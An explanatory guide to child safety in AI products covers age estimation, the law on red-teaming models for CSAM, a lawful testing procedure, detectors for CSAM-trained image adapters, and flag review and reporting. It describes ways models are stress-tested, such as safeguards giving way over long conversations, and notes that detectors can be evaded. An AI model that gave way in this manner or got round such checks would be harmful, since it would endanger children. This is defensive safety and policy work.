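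TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports the opposite error: the system placed some adults in the teenage version, and they objected to giving up privacy to get out of it. This error trades off against treating children as adults, but neither OpenAI's explanations nor the press reports give a rate for it. Suppose a service has 100,000 child users and 900,000 adults. If it misses 12% of the children and misclassifies 5% of the adults, 12,000 children get adult settings and 45,000 adults get teenage ones. About a third of the accounts with teenage settings then belong to adults.

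An adult wrongly classified as a child can correct the mistake by proving their age, but a child wrongly given adult settings may not want to correct it. A company should therefore choose a threshold that misses fewer children, even if it inconveniences more adults. It should also offer a way to verify age without keeping a copy of an identity document.

A developer whose app runs inside another service may have only the conversation to help judge whether a user is a minor. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system for this situation and tested it on synthetic Chinese dialogues. A single clue can be misleading, since a user who mentions an exam may be a pupil, a parent, a teacher or an adult remembering school. The system therefore has to identify whom each clue describes and quote the words it relies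 on. This raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 6.4 percentage points over asking the same kind of language model directly.

That improvement may not carry over to real children, because the dialogues were artificial and half the test speakers were minors. The system also treats a speaker as an adult when the evidence is insufficient. Zhang and colleagues say a deployed system could instead ask for clarification or apply a cautious policy. A companion app should do one of these before allowing any sexual content.

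The other checks should keep running whatever the age estimate is. If a user with an adult account says they are 13, the software should apply the limits for children immediately and leave settling the account's age for later. A wrong age estimate matters less if a company does not offer sexual conversations at all, although the company still has to check that its chatbot does not start them.

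## Red-teaming for child safety within the law

Testers usually check whether a model will produce harmful content by asking for it. If they ask an image model for CSAM and its safeguards fail, the testers have made an illegal image. Companies therefore have to rely mainly on indirect tests.

### The legal risk in the US

As of September 2025, US federal law had no exemption for good-faith testers, and the federal government had authorised only NCMEC to handle child sexual abuse material (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

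A tester's legal risk depends partly on what the model produces, because US law treats images of wholly generated children differently from images of real ones, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. The tester cannot control the output in advance, because a model may reproduce a real child's face from its training data.

In a July 2025 report, Pfefferkorn and her Stanford co-authors recommended that Congress let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders face no such limit. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said Thorn would do more of this research itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who can legally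 store and review the material.

These accounts are convincing evidence of a legal obstacle, but they don't show how much testing it prevents. Few companies discuss this work in public. Anthropic said its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material but did not explain how. Some companies might do little testing even if the law allowed it.

### Arguments over a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow one for testing models. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a policy against prosecuting such tests, as it did for good-faith cybersecurity research in 2022. An executive order is another option, but a later administration could withdraw either the policy or the order. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would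 not scale.

One objection is that offenders could pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but not an employee who abuses the role or an offender who sets up a company, so the law would also need to require supervision and records.

Another objection is political. Pfefferkorn has met people in Congress who see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. This is a weak reason to reject a narrow law, which could protect testing without excusing a company that releases an unsafe model.

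A safe harbour also does not require anyone to use it. After the scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings and a safe harbour, according to Newser. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports a safe harbour but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. Congress could address this by combining the protection with a duty to test.

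Some states have already acted. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state exemption does not protect against federal prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, published in April 2026, asks states to allow a safe harbour for good-faith CSAM prevention. In July 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still described generating CSAM as illegal in the US for any purpose, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. A US company should plan its tests assuming it has no legal protection, and ask a lawyer whether that has changed.

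### The UK scheme for authorised testers

In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would authorise particular technology companies and child-safety charities to check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

Under the scheme described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), a minister would authorise a person or organisation to investigate whether a technology can create prohibited material or has been adapted to do so. The tester would then have a defence to the relevant offences. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Ministers could attach conditions, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Regulations could make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. In the House of Lords, the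 government promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but the Act does not itself authorise anyone to carry out testing. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published that May, describes the testing defence as a power for ministers to permit testing. Ministers must first make regulations, which Parliament must approve. Only some parts of the Act had come into force by the start of July, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A British company should therefore not generate CSAM as a test unless the regulations are in force and it has its own authorisation.

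This approach deals with impostors better than a general exemption would, because officials can check each applicant. It will also be slower, and a small company may find it easier to pay an authorised tester than to become one.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text marks this section as not yet in force. The section includes a defence for people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. That defence applies to the new offence, so a company that examines a suspicious model should not assume that it may also use the model to generate images. A hosting service is protected if it did not know that a user's file was such a tool and removed it promptly after finding out.

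### How to run the tests

In July 2026, the Tech Coalition, the industry group for child safety, published a short guide titled *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*. It advises companies to test with lawful content and scenarios instead of trying to produce illegal content. The guide describes principles more than steps. The procedure below applies these principles, with some additions.

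1. Take legal advice and write a protocol before testing begins. It should set out what testers may request, what they must never request, and who can stop a test. The advice should cover every country where a tester works, including contractors' countries, and should cover text as well as images because some countries prohibit written material too.
2. Draw up a list of threats with child-safety experts. They can identify which risks the team can test directly and which need a harmless substitute. The list should fit the product. For a companion app it might start with sexual replies to a child, and for a photo editor with changes to an uploaded picture.
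3. Test text first, with any image generator switched off. Check that the model refuses to help with grooming or sextortion, gives useful help to a child who reports abuse, and follows its rules for children when a user says they are 13.
4. Test an image or video model's two component abilities separately. One set of tests checks whether it can produce adult sexual content, and the other whether it can produce realistic children in ordinary, clothed scenes. Keep the two sets apart, and never ask for a combination.
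5. Test the input filter without passing anything to the model. The filter can score a text request by itself, so no image results if it misses one. To test file matching, put the hash of a harmless picture on a private test list and check that the product blocks the picture.
6. Test the output filter with harmless substitutes. This can show that the filter checks every picture and that a high score blocks it. Only a body that may hold CSAM can measure how much real abuse material the classifier finds.
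7. Repeat the tests in every language the product offers, and in long conversations. A model may refuse a direct request but give way after many messages, or start sexual talk that the user did not ask for.
8. Fix the faults and test again, using some tests that the engineers have not seen. Otherwise a model may pass because it has learned to refuse the old test requests and little else.

Human testers and automated tests find different faults. A specialist can notice a new kind of misuse that software may miss, but can try only a few hundred cases, while software can run many thousands. The Tech Coalition recommends using the results of each method to answer the questions it is suited to. A small company could have a specialist explore the product first, then automate variations on the cases where it fails.

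Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that test requests may not reflect how offenders behave, and that fixed tests soon become outdated. The company should therefore update its list of threats as moderators and hotlines report new forms of abuse.

### Stop rules and accidental illegal output

The protocol should tell testers when to stop, so that they do not have to decide under pressure. In an image test, they should stop at the first picture that looks sexual and might show a child, or earlier if the results are moving toward one. In a text test, one sexual sentence about a child is enough to record a failure, and continuing the conversation adds little.

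When a test produces an illegal image, engineers must not try to reproduce the fault to confirm it, as they normally would, because they would be deliberately seeking another illegal image. The tester should not copy the image, take a screenshot or send it to a colleague. They should leave it where it is, restrict access and call the person named in the protocol. Engineers can work from the prompt, model version and settings, and test a fix on the input filter alone or with harmless substitutes.

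If illegal material appears during a test, the company must still report it to NCMEC or the relevant national authority. The Tech Coalition made a standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, including images from red-teaming. Companies can use it to explain that the file came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so investigators don't spend time looking for an offender among the testers. A company should set up this reporting route before its first test.

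### What zero failures can show

Suppose a chatbot passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, passing all 300 therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower rates.

After *n* tests without a failure, the highest rate still consistent with the result is roughly 3/*n*.

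| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

If users make 10,000 harmful requests a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a month.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 tests are 15 versions of each of 20 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 20 tests, and the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Offenders look for weaknesses and repeat whatever works, so their success rate could be higher than the average from any fixed set of tests.

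If a company grades the replies with software that detects only 90% of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.1% even after 300 apparent passes. People should therefore check a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

### What component tests and substitutes leave unproved

According to Mithani, Thorn assumes that a model with both component abilities can produce CSAM, since models can combine concepts. On that assumption, the tests in step 4 lead to the following conclusions.

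| Adult sexual content | Realistic children | What the company should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model can produce CSAM unless safeguards stop it |
| Yes | No | The risk is lower, but users may add the missing ability to a downloaded copy |
| No | Yes | The same, and an editing tool may still alter an uploaded photograph |
| No | No | The risk is lowest, provided the tests were thorough |

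The component tests do not measure how easily a model combines the two abilities. A model that combines them in half of all attempts would get the same "yes" results as one that does so in one of 10,000. A "no" is also less certain than a "yes", because one successful picture proves that the model has the ability, while failed attempts may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompts.

Tests with harmless combinations, such as the child in glasses, do not measure how often a model produces CSAM either. A company can use these substitutes to find faults and compare two versions of its model, but it should not publish the results as a CSAM failure rate. If a new version does worse on the same substitutes, the company has a good reason to delay it, even though the size of the real risk remains unknown.

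### How to read child-safety results in a system card

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and tests. A useful child-safety section gives separate results for single requests, long conversations and refusals of harmless requests.

A single-turn score, the share of individual requests that a model handles acceptably, does not directly show how often the model will fail in a conversation. If a model fails in one reply out of 1,000 and each reply is independent, it has about a 5% chance of failing at least once in 50 replies. The real figure, which only a multi-turn test can measure, could be lower if the model fails only on a few topics, or higher if a user's persistence gradually makes the model less likely to refuse.

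The score for harmless requests shows whether the developer achieved safety by making the model refuse too much. If a service receives 100,000 harmless questions about child safety each month, a model that wrongly refuses 2% of them leaves 2,000 unanswered. The card should describe the requests tested, because a request for a children's party recipe is an easier test than a survivor's account of abuse.

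A count of failures is almost useless without the number of tests. The Tech Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of 10 million. A rise in failures from one system card to the next could mean that the model got worse, the tests got harder or the developer got better at finding failures. To tell these apart, the developer should run the old and new models on the same tests. Scores from two companies are rarely comparable, because each may choose its own requests and grading rules.

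This warning is fair, but companies can also use it to excuse bad results. If a developer says its failures rose because testing improved, it should show how the previous model performs on the improved tests.

A model can score well on safety tests that miss much of the risk. Kale and colleagues point to fundamental gaps in safety tests for images, audio and video, and note that most assessments cover a single model instead of the whole system. A test of a chatbot's text does not cover its image tool, its memory of earlier conversations or an app that another company builds on it. Without a public benchmark, outsiders cannot easily check a developer's score. A customer should ask which languages, types of media and product settings the tests covered, and run its own tests on anything those tests left out.

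### An audit that generates no images

Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn have developed a way to look for signs that a model was trained on CSAM without generating any images. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) applies the method to adapters, small files that change what an existing image model can do. People make adapters by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of adjustments and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Artists use them to add a style or character, but offenders also make and exchange adapters for CSAM, some of which target a particular child.

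The image models in the study turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The audit examines the models' internal calculations during those steps.

1. Load the adapter into the model it was made for.
2. Feed the model samples of random noise, without a written request.
3. Record the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally, in selected layers at each step.
4. Average them over the steps and noise samples to get one list of numbers for the adapter.
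5. Use a classifier trained on adapters of known types to decide whether the adapter was trained on harmless content, adult sexual content or CSAM.

The software never converts the result into an image. Optimizing the noise might have improved accuracy, but the researchers decided against it because the noise might lead the model towards CSAM, and a court might see the attempt as intent to generate it.

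They tested the method on three image models, using about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from the hosting site Civitai and 126 adapters specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held the CSAM adapters throughout the testing. The method identified all 126 CSAM adapters. The last column below shows the calculation for zero failures applied to each result.

| Image model | CSAM adapters | Missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
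|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% |

The 100% figure is the method's recall, though a press release on WebWire calls it accuracy. The method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for FLUX.1-dev. It also classified roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as CSAM adapters, though some of these may have been trained on abuse material.

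For a platform with many uploads, even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 new adapters are specialised for CSAM and the method finds them all. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 others, so only one flag in 11 is correct. At 4.21%, only one in 43 is correct. A platform could reasonably hold back flagged adapters while staff check the description, sample pictures and uploader's history, but it should not accuse the uploader based on the flag alone. Staff cannot lawfully confirm a flag by generating an image, so difficult cases need a body with legal authority to investigate.

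On Civitai, adapters for adult content tended to contain larger adjustments than harmless ones, so a classifier could appear to recognise content while only measuring the size of those adjustments. A strength of the study is that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested for this by removing the size differences. A simpler method that reads the adapter's parameters then became less accurate, while theirs did not.

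The audit's main limit is that it detects direct training on CSAM, not a general ability to produce it. An ordinary model that can combine children with sexual content may never have trained on CSAM, and the study did not test whether the method could recognise such a model. It also does not establish what happens when someone combines several adapters. The researchers present their results as evidence that the groups can be separated in their data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in use. They withheld details of how they obtained and verified the CSAM adapters to avoid helping offenders, which also makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

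### Screening the adapter file itself

The UK AI Security Institute has tested a cheaper approach that does not run the image model at all. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, read the adapter's parameters, also called weights. Each adjustment to the model is a table of numbers, Δ*W*, which in a simplified form can be written as:

Δ*W* = *γwa*ᵀ

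Here *a* is the cue that activates the adjustment, *w* is the direction in which it pushes the model's output, and *γ* is its strength. The researchers can recover *w* from the table with standard linear algebra, without knowing the cue. They do this for several layers, join the results and give them to a simple classifier.

The researchers could not lawfully train on CSAM, so they used the apparent age of people in ordinary synthetic face pictures as a substitute. They trained 300 adapters, each on pictures of children, young people or adults. A classifier separated the three groups of adapters with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It made no confident age prediction for any of 627 adapters trained on unrelated subjects such as birds and buildings, which matters because most uploads have nothing to do with children.

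The method could also help when an adapter's description is false or incomplete. Of 63,288 adapters on a large hosting platform, only 21% came with detailed training records. In another test, the effects of what the adapters had learned about age appeared only in response to a particular word. The classifier still recognised the child group with a score of 0.96, but it scored only 0.68 on young people, which is a serious weakness for this purpose because older teenagers are children in law.

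These results show that software can tell what a simple adapter was trained on, but not that it can find CSAM adapters, because none of the test adapters combined children with sexual content. Many lawful adapters depict children, for instance for picture books, so a platform cannot treat "child" as a sign of abuse. Real adapters also often cover several subjects, while most of those in the study covered one. Africa and colleagues found two moderately effective ways to evade their method and withheld the details.

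The two methods make partly different mistakes. On a test with seven harmless categories, combining them raised the score to at least 0.993, from 0.976 for the weights alone and 0.986 for the activations alone. A platform could run the weight check, which takes less compute, on every upload and the activation audit only on those that look suspicious, but this would miss any adapter that the weight check passed by mistake. A platform with enough resources should run both on every upload. An authorised body should test the combination on real CSAM adapters before anyone relies on it.

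### Deciding whether to release

The company should write down its conditions for release before it sees the test results. Otherwise a team close to a launch date may decide that the failures it found are acceptable. Whoever decides on the release should have the authority to delay it and should not be responsible for meeting the launch date.

| What the tests find | Decision |
|---|---|
| An ordinary request leads to a sexual image that may show a child | Do not release until the company has found and fixed the cause |
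| The model can produce both adult sexual content and realistic children | Keep it on the company's servers, with checks on requests and pictures |
| A chatbot becomes sexual with a user who says they are a child | Delay release for everyone, because many children do not give their real age |
| Safeguards fail in one language | Leave that language out until they pass |
| The tests find no failures, but there were few of them | Release to a small group and continue testing |

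A company should not base its release decision on an average score alone. A model that passes 99.9% of tests but sends sexual messages to children in the remaining 0.1% is not ready for release. Sometimes refusing a harmless question about child development is also a fault, but the company can correct it after release.

Open-weight models need a stricter standard because their release cannot be undone. If such a model has both component abilities, the developer should not publish it.

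The decision should apply to a particular version of the product. A new model, a voice feature or a connection to an image tool can invalidate earlier results, so each requires new tests. The next round should also cover abuse that appeared after launch and repeat the old tests, to check that fixing one fault has not brought back another.

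## What to do when a control raises a flag

After release, a product's filters will flag uploads, prompts and outputs every day, and many of those flags will be wrong. OpenAI advises developers to write a response playbook covering who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases, what happens to users and who makes those decisions. Without one, the person on call must decide alone whether to open a file, call the police or suspend a customer.

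### A flagged upload and a flagged prompt

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to an image editor. It matches nothing on a hash list, but the classifier gives it a high score. Another user asks the product's chatbot for a sexual image of a child. A company could handle the two cases like this:

| Step | The upload | The prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stop the editor from processing the file | Refuse and generate nothing |
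| Restrict access | Move the file to storage that only named reviewers can open, and log each opening | Limit access to the conversation in the same way |
| Review | A trained person looks at the picture, blurred and in grey at first | A trained person reads the prompt and the messages around it |
| Decide | A second reviewer checks any finding of abuse | The same |
| Report and preserve | Report to NCMEC and keep a secure copy | Report a suspected offence or a child at risk, and keep what was reported |
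| Act on the account | Close it | Warn or suspend, or close it if the intent is clear |
| Hear an appeal | Give the case to someone who took no part in the decision | The same |
| Correct the system | Record the score and the outcome, and adjust the threshold if errors recur | Add similar requests to the text tests, and fix the filter or the model |

If either case suggests that a child is in immediate danger, the reviewer should call the police at once. The company should also check with the police before telling the user anything, because a warning could prompt an abuser to destroy evidence. If the photograph is innocent, the company should release it and lift any restriction the same day.

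### What US law requires

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, imposes the duty to report on companies that let users send electronic communications or that store or process data for the public. A company that hosts a chatbot or image generator probably fits that description, but one that only publishes a model's parameters may not.

A company under this duty must report to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has actual knowledge of apparent CSAM, child sex trafficking or enticement of a child into sexual activity. It may also report CSAM offences that seem to be planned or imminent. The duty covers the upload in the example once a reviewer confirms what it shows. The prompt is harder to classify because an attempt to make CSAM may be an offence, while a request for a story about a fictional child may not be. OpenAI reports both uploads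 of CSAM and requests for it.

The statute's list of offences leaves out the obscenity law that prosecutors rely on when the child in an image is wholly generated. A company should still report photorealistic images of this kind, because reviewers often cannot tell whether the child is real.

The reporting law does not require a company to monitor its users or search for abuse. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report what it has found faces a fine of up to $600,000 the first time, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. The maximums rise to $850,000 and $1 million, respectively, for later failures.

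After reporting, the company must preserve the contents of the report for one year, along with any accessible files that give context. The U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days. The company may keep the material for longer to help prevent child exploitation. It must store the material securely, in line with NIST's cybersecurity framework, and give staff only the access they need for preservation. Engineers should therefore not use the preserved files for training. They can correct a threshold using scores and reviewers' decisions, and leave retraining on abuse images to an organization legally allowed to do it.

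### How the UK and the EU differ

The UK's Online Safety Act includes a duty to report child exploitation content to the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime. A UK company must report all such content that it detects and has not already reported. A foreign company must report only content that has a link to the UK and that it does not already report elsewhere, for instance to NCMEC. Like the Act's other duties, this one may not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user. Companies should check which parts of the duty are in force.

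In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the police promptly when it suspects a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. The report goes to the authorities of the member state concerned, not to a single clearing house like NCMEC. The Act sets no one-year preservation period, and data-protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data. A company operating in both the US and the EU needs a retention rule for each, because a file that US law requires it to keep may need a separate legal basis in the EU.

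Reports to NCMEC also reach other countries. NCMEC says that 77% of its 2025 reports involved users outside the US, and that nearly a quarter of the more than 2,000 companies registered to report are foreign and signed up voluntarily.

### What makes a report useful

US law lets a company decide what to include in a report, so a company could meet its legal duty with a report that nobody can use.

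Investigators first need to know where the user is, because without a location NCMEC cannot send the case to the right police force. The report should give the IP address the user connected from, the date, time and time zone, and the port number, which helps distinguish customers who share an IP address. It should also include the name, email address, date of birth and device identifiers on the account, even if some of them are false.

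An AI company should explain in its report what its product did. If the report contains only a picture, investigators cannot tell whether the user uploaded it, altered it or generated it from a written request. The company should send the original upload, the prompt and any output as separate items, and state whether the model refused. The "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form cannot convey these details, and Pfefferkorn notes that the form also has no field for a hash match's identifier. Until the form changes, the company should put the details and the identifier in the free-text box.

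The report should say whether the content is a photograph, an altered photograph or entirely AI-generated, and how the company knows. *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt) recommends that developers mark their models' output to help safety teams and police, even though offenders have little incentive to disclose that an image is AI-generated.

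Finally, the company should state whether one of its staff viewed the file, because this can decide whether US police may open it without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched email attachments to known material, and investigators opened the attachments without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled against the investigators because no Google employee had looked at the files. Another appeals court had allowed a similar search in *United States v. Miller* a year earlier. Having a person view every match would avoid the problem, but it would expose staff to far more abuse. A company could reserve human review for new material and urgent cases, and state in other reports that nobody viewed the file.

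### What NCMEC and police say about the reports

More than 10% of the reports that companies sent in 2025 did not contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC named 12 companies that left out this information in over half their reports. Four of them sell or develop AI: Amazon AI Services, xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* gives details from NCMEC's letter to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley. Investigators could not act on more than 90% of xAI's reports as first submitted because the reports contained too little information about the user. NCMEC raised the problem with xAI at its headquarters and then had to raise it with X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more information. None of Invoke's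 2,838 reports contained a usable location, although Invoke had signed Thorn's safety principles in 2024.

Companies can also send too much irrelevant material. TikTok and Discord routinely sent content unrelated to child exploitation, and staff had to search through it for the relevant cases. More than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which police gave feedback were not actionable, which is worse than NCMEC's overall figures would suggest. Police may be more likely to comment on bad reports, so this percentage may not hold for all of Snapchat's reports.

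By August 2026, NCMEC said all eight companies in Grassley's inquiry had significantly improved. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, xAI's reports now include the user's name, date of birth and email address, the prompt where there is one, and, in most reports, location information. Amazon has people check matches from the public web before it reports them.

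The committee credits Grassley's inquiry with the improvements, and NCMEC's letter supports that. But NCMEC had also seen improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026, before the inquiry opened in April. Private complaints and bad publicity probably helped too. It is easier for a new company to send NCMEC a few reports and ask whether they are usable before automating thousands.

### Refusals, warnings, pauses and bans

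A company needs more than one response to users, because flags differ in both seriousness and certainty.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Every request for abuse material | The user can try again |
| Warning with a route to help | A first attempt to find material, or an unclear one | A determined user can ignore it |
| Suspension | Repeated attempts, or a serious flag awaiting review | Some innocent users lose access for a time |
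| Closure | Confirmed abuse material or clear intent to abuse a child | The user may return under another name |

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT that interrupt a user who tries to find abuse material, explain the consequences and point to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available, according to Newsroom America. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

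This is milder than the policy OpenAI described in September 2025, when it said it reported and banned any user who tried to upload or generate CSAM. The two are compatible if warnings go to people who search for material and bans to people who try to upload or generate it. Other companies should make that distinction explicit, so that a reviewer does not respond to a confirmed abuse file with a one-day pause for a first offence.

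A short pause is a sensible response to an uncertain flag, because an innocent user loses access for a day rather than losing the whole account. But even a warning can hurt an innocent user. For example, a survivor who asked about their own abuse could receive a message about the consequences of offending. The message should therefore describe what the system detected without calling the user an offender, and should also offer help for victims.

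When a company removes a conversation from the user's view, it has to keep a secure copy of anything it reports. It should also look for banned users who return. OpenAI suggests using email addresses and device identifiers. People in one household may share a device, so the company should investigate further before banning an account that matches only on the device.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

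The largest trial of such warnings began on Pornhub's UK site in March 2022. When someone searched for abuse material, the site showed a warning and a chatbot called reThink, which directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential service for people worried about their own sexual behaviour. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the service, built the chatbot with the IWF and Pornhub's owner, Aylo.

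*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times by August 2023. It led to 1,656 requests for information about the service, about one per 1,700 appearances, and 490 visits to the service's website, about one per 5,700. In their slides, *reThink Chatbot*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues add that 46 people who contacted the helpline said they had come across the chatbot.

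Very few people sought help, but searches for abuse material fell over the trial, and in 82% of the sessions with a warning, the user made no further such search after the first warning. Some of these users might have stopped anyway, and others may have continued on another site. WIRED's headline, *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*, overstates the evidence, because the millions are warnings and sessions, and one person can account for many of them.

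Interviews with people arrested for viewing abuse images are less encouraging. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen a warning, and those who had closed the page or ignored it. One recalled a message about illegal images and said, "I carried on." The study necessarily understates how well warnings work because it cannot include people whom a warning stopped before they were arrested, but it does show that a warning cannot be the only control.

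Warnings may also reduce grooming. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes a randomised trial on an online service run by the Japanese company CyberAgent, in which messages to high-risk users reduced online risks related to sexual abuse among female users. Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than the Pornhub trial. However, the trial concerned contact between people, and the effect may differ when somebody is alone with a chatbot.

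On balance, the evidence supports using warnings in addition to blocking. Warnings cost little and stop some people early. A company should measure how many users try again after a warning, and ideally vary the wording at random to learn which version works best.

### When the company accuses the wrong person

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. The New York Times reported in August 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account, and that he had lost his phone number and years of emails and family photographs.

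A parent today might send the same photograph to a chatbot and ask what the rash is. A reviewer couldn't tell from the picture alone why it was sent, so the reviewer also needs to see the question that came with it. The father's appeal failed even after he had evidence that should have settled the matter, which suggests that the appeal procedure was as much at fault as the software.

Tools that classify users rather than images can also make errors. NCMEC complained that Meta had not dealt with false positives from its "adult classifier", which flags people who may be lying about their age.

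A second reviewer can prevent many wrongful accusations. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 flagged images are abusive, and a reviewer wrongly confirms 2% of the other 8,000. The company would then accuse 160 innocent people. If another reviewer checks every confirmed image and makes mistakes at the same rate, only about three of those accusations remain. In practice the number would be higher, because the two reviewers would tend to make the same mistakes, for example about an adult who looks 16. At a minute an image, the second check takes about 36 hours, which is little time to spend to avoid most of those accusations.

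Anyone whose account the company closes should be able to appeal, and a fair procedure would include the following:

- The company tells the user which rule it applied and how to appeal, unless the police ask it to wait. It never sends the disputed image back.
- Someone who took no part in the first decision considers the appeal, along with any new evidence, such as a doctor's letter or the outcome of a police investigation.
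- The company sets a deadline for its answer and keeps the user's other data until then, so that a successful appeal can restore it.
- If the appeal succeeds, the company restores the account, tells NCMEC that the report was wrong and withdraws any hash or warning it has passed to other companies.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account. Larger online platforms must also accept internal appeals for at least six months, and may not use software alone to decide them.

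An appeal cannot undo all the harm of a mistaken report. By the time the company corrects it, police may have searched the user's home or a court may have restricted the user's contact with their children. The company therefore has to do most of its checking before it reports, at least where no child seems to be in immediate danger.

### Sharing signals through Lantern

An offender may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and use an image generator to make material for blackmail. Each company sees only what happens on its own service. Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition launched in November 2023, lets companies share signals about these accounts, such as email addresses, usernames and hashes. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has begun taking part.

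In an early pilot, the file host MEGA shared web addresses that led Meta to remove more than 10,000 accounts and pages, according to the Tech Coalition. This count shows how much one company's information can help another, but it doesn't measure how many of the removals were correct.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the father in San Francisco had lost accounts at five companies instead of one, he would have needed to win five appeals. A company that receives a signal should examine its own records and act only on what it finds there. It should also record where the signal came from, so that it can reverse its decision if the sender withdraws the signal.

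Once a company has reported to NCMEC, US law also restricts whom it may give the reported information to. Section 2258A lists only NCMEC, the police and people entitled to the information through legal process. A company should never share the images with other companies, and it needs legal advice on which account details it can put into Lantern.

### Free review software

Coop is free software from ROOST for handling flags. It provides review queues, automatic enforcement rules, records of decisions, appeals and reporting to NCMEC. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting* explains that Coop sends suspected CSAM to a separate queue for manual review and then submits the report. A company using Coop has to register with NCMEC first.

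ROOST calls Coop the only free tool that offers both review and reporting. With it, a small company doesn't have to build either, and its reviewers don't have to copy account details into a form by hand. But the company runs Coop on its own servers, so it remains responsible for securing the files. It also has to make sure its product passes the prompt, the upload and the user's identifiers to Coop, or the reports will be incomplete.

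### How many reviewers a company needs

Reviewing 10,000 flags at one minute each takes about 167 hours. Nobody should review abuse images full-time, and the moderators who audited NCMEC's hash list did not. If each person reviews for 20 hours a week, a company needs nine reviewers to handle 10,000 flags a week, or two to handle 10,000 a month. Two people cannot cover nights, holidays and illness, however.

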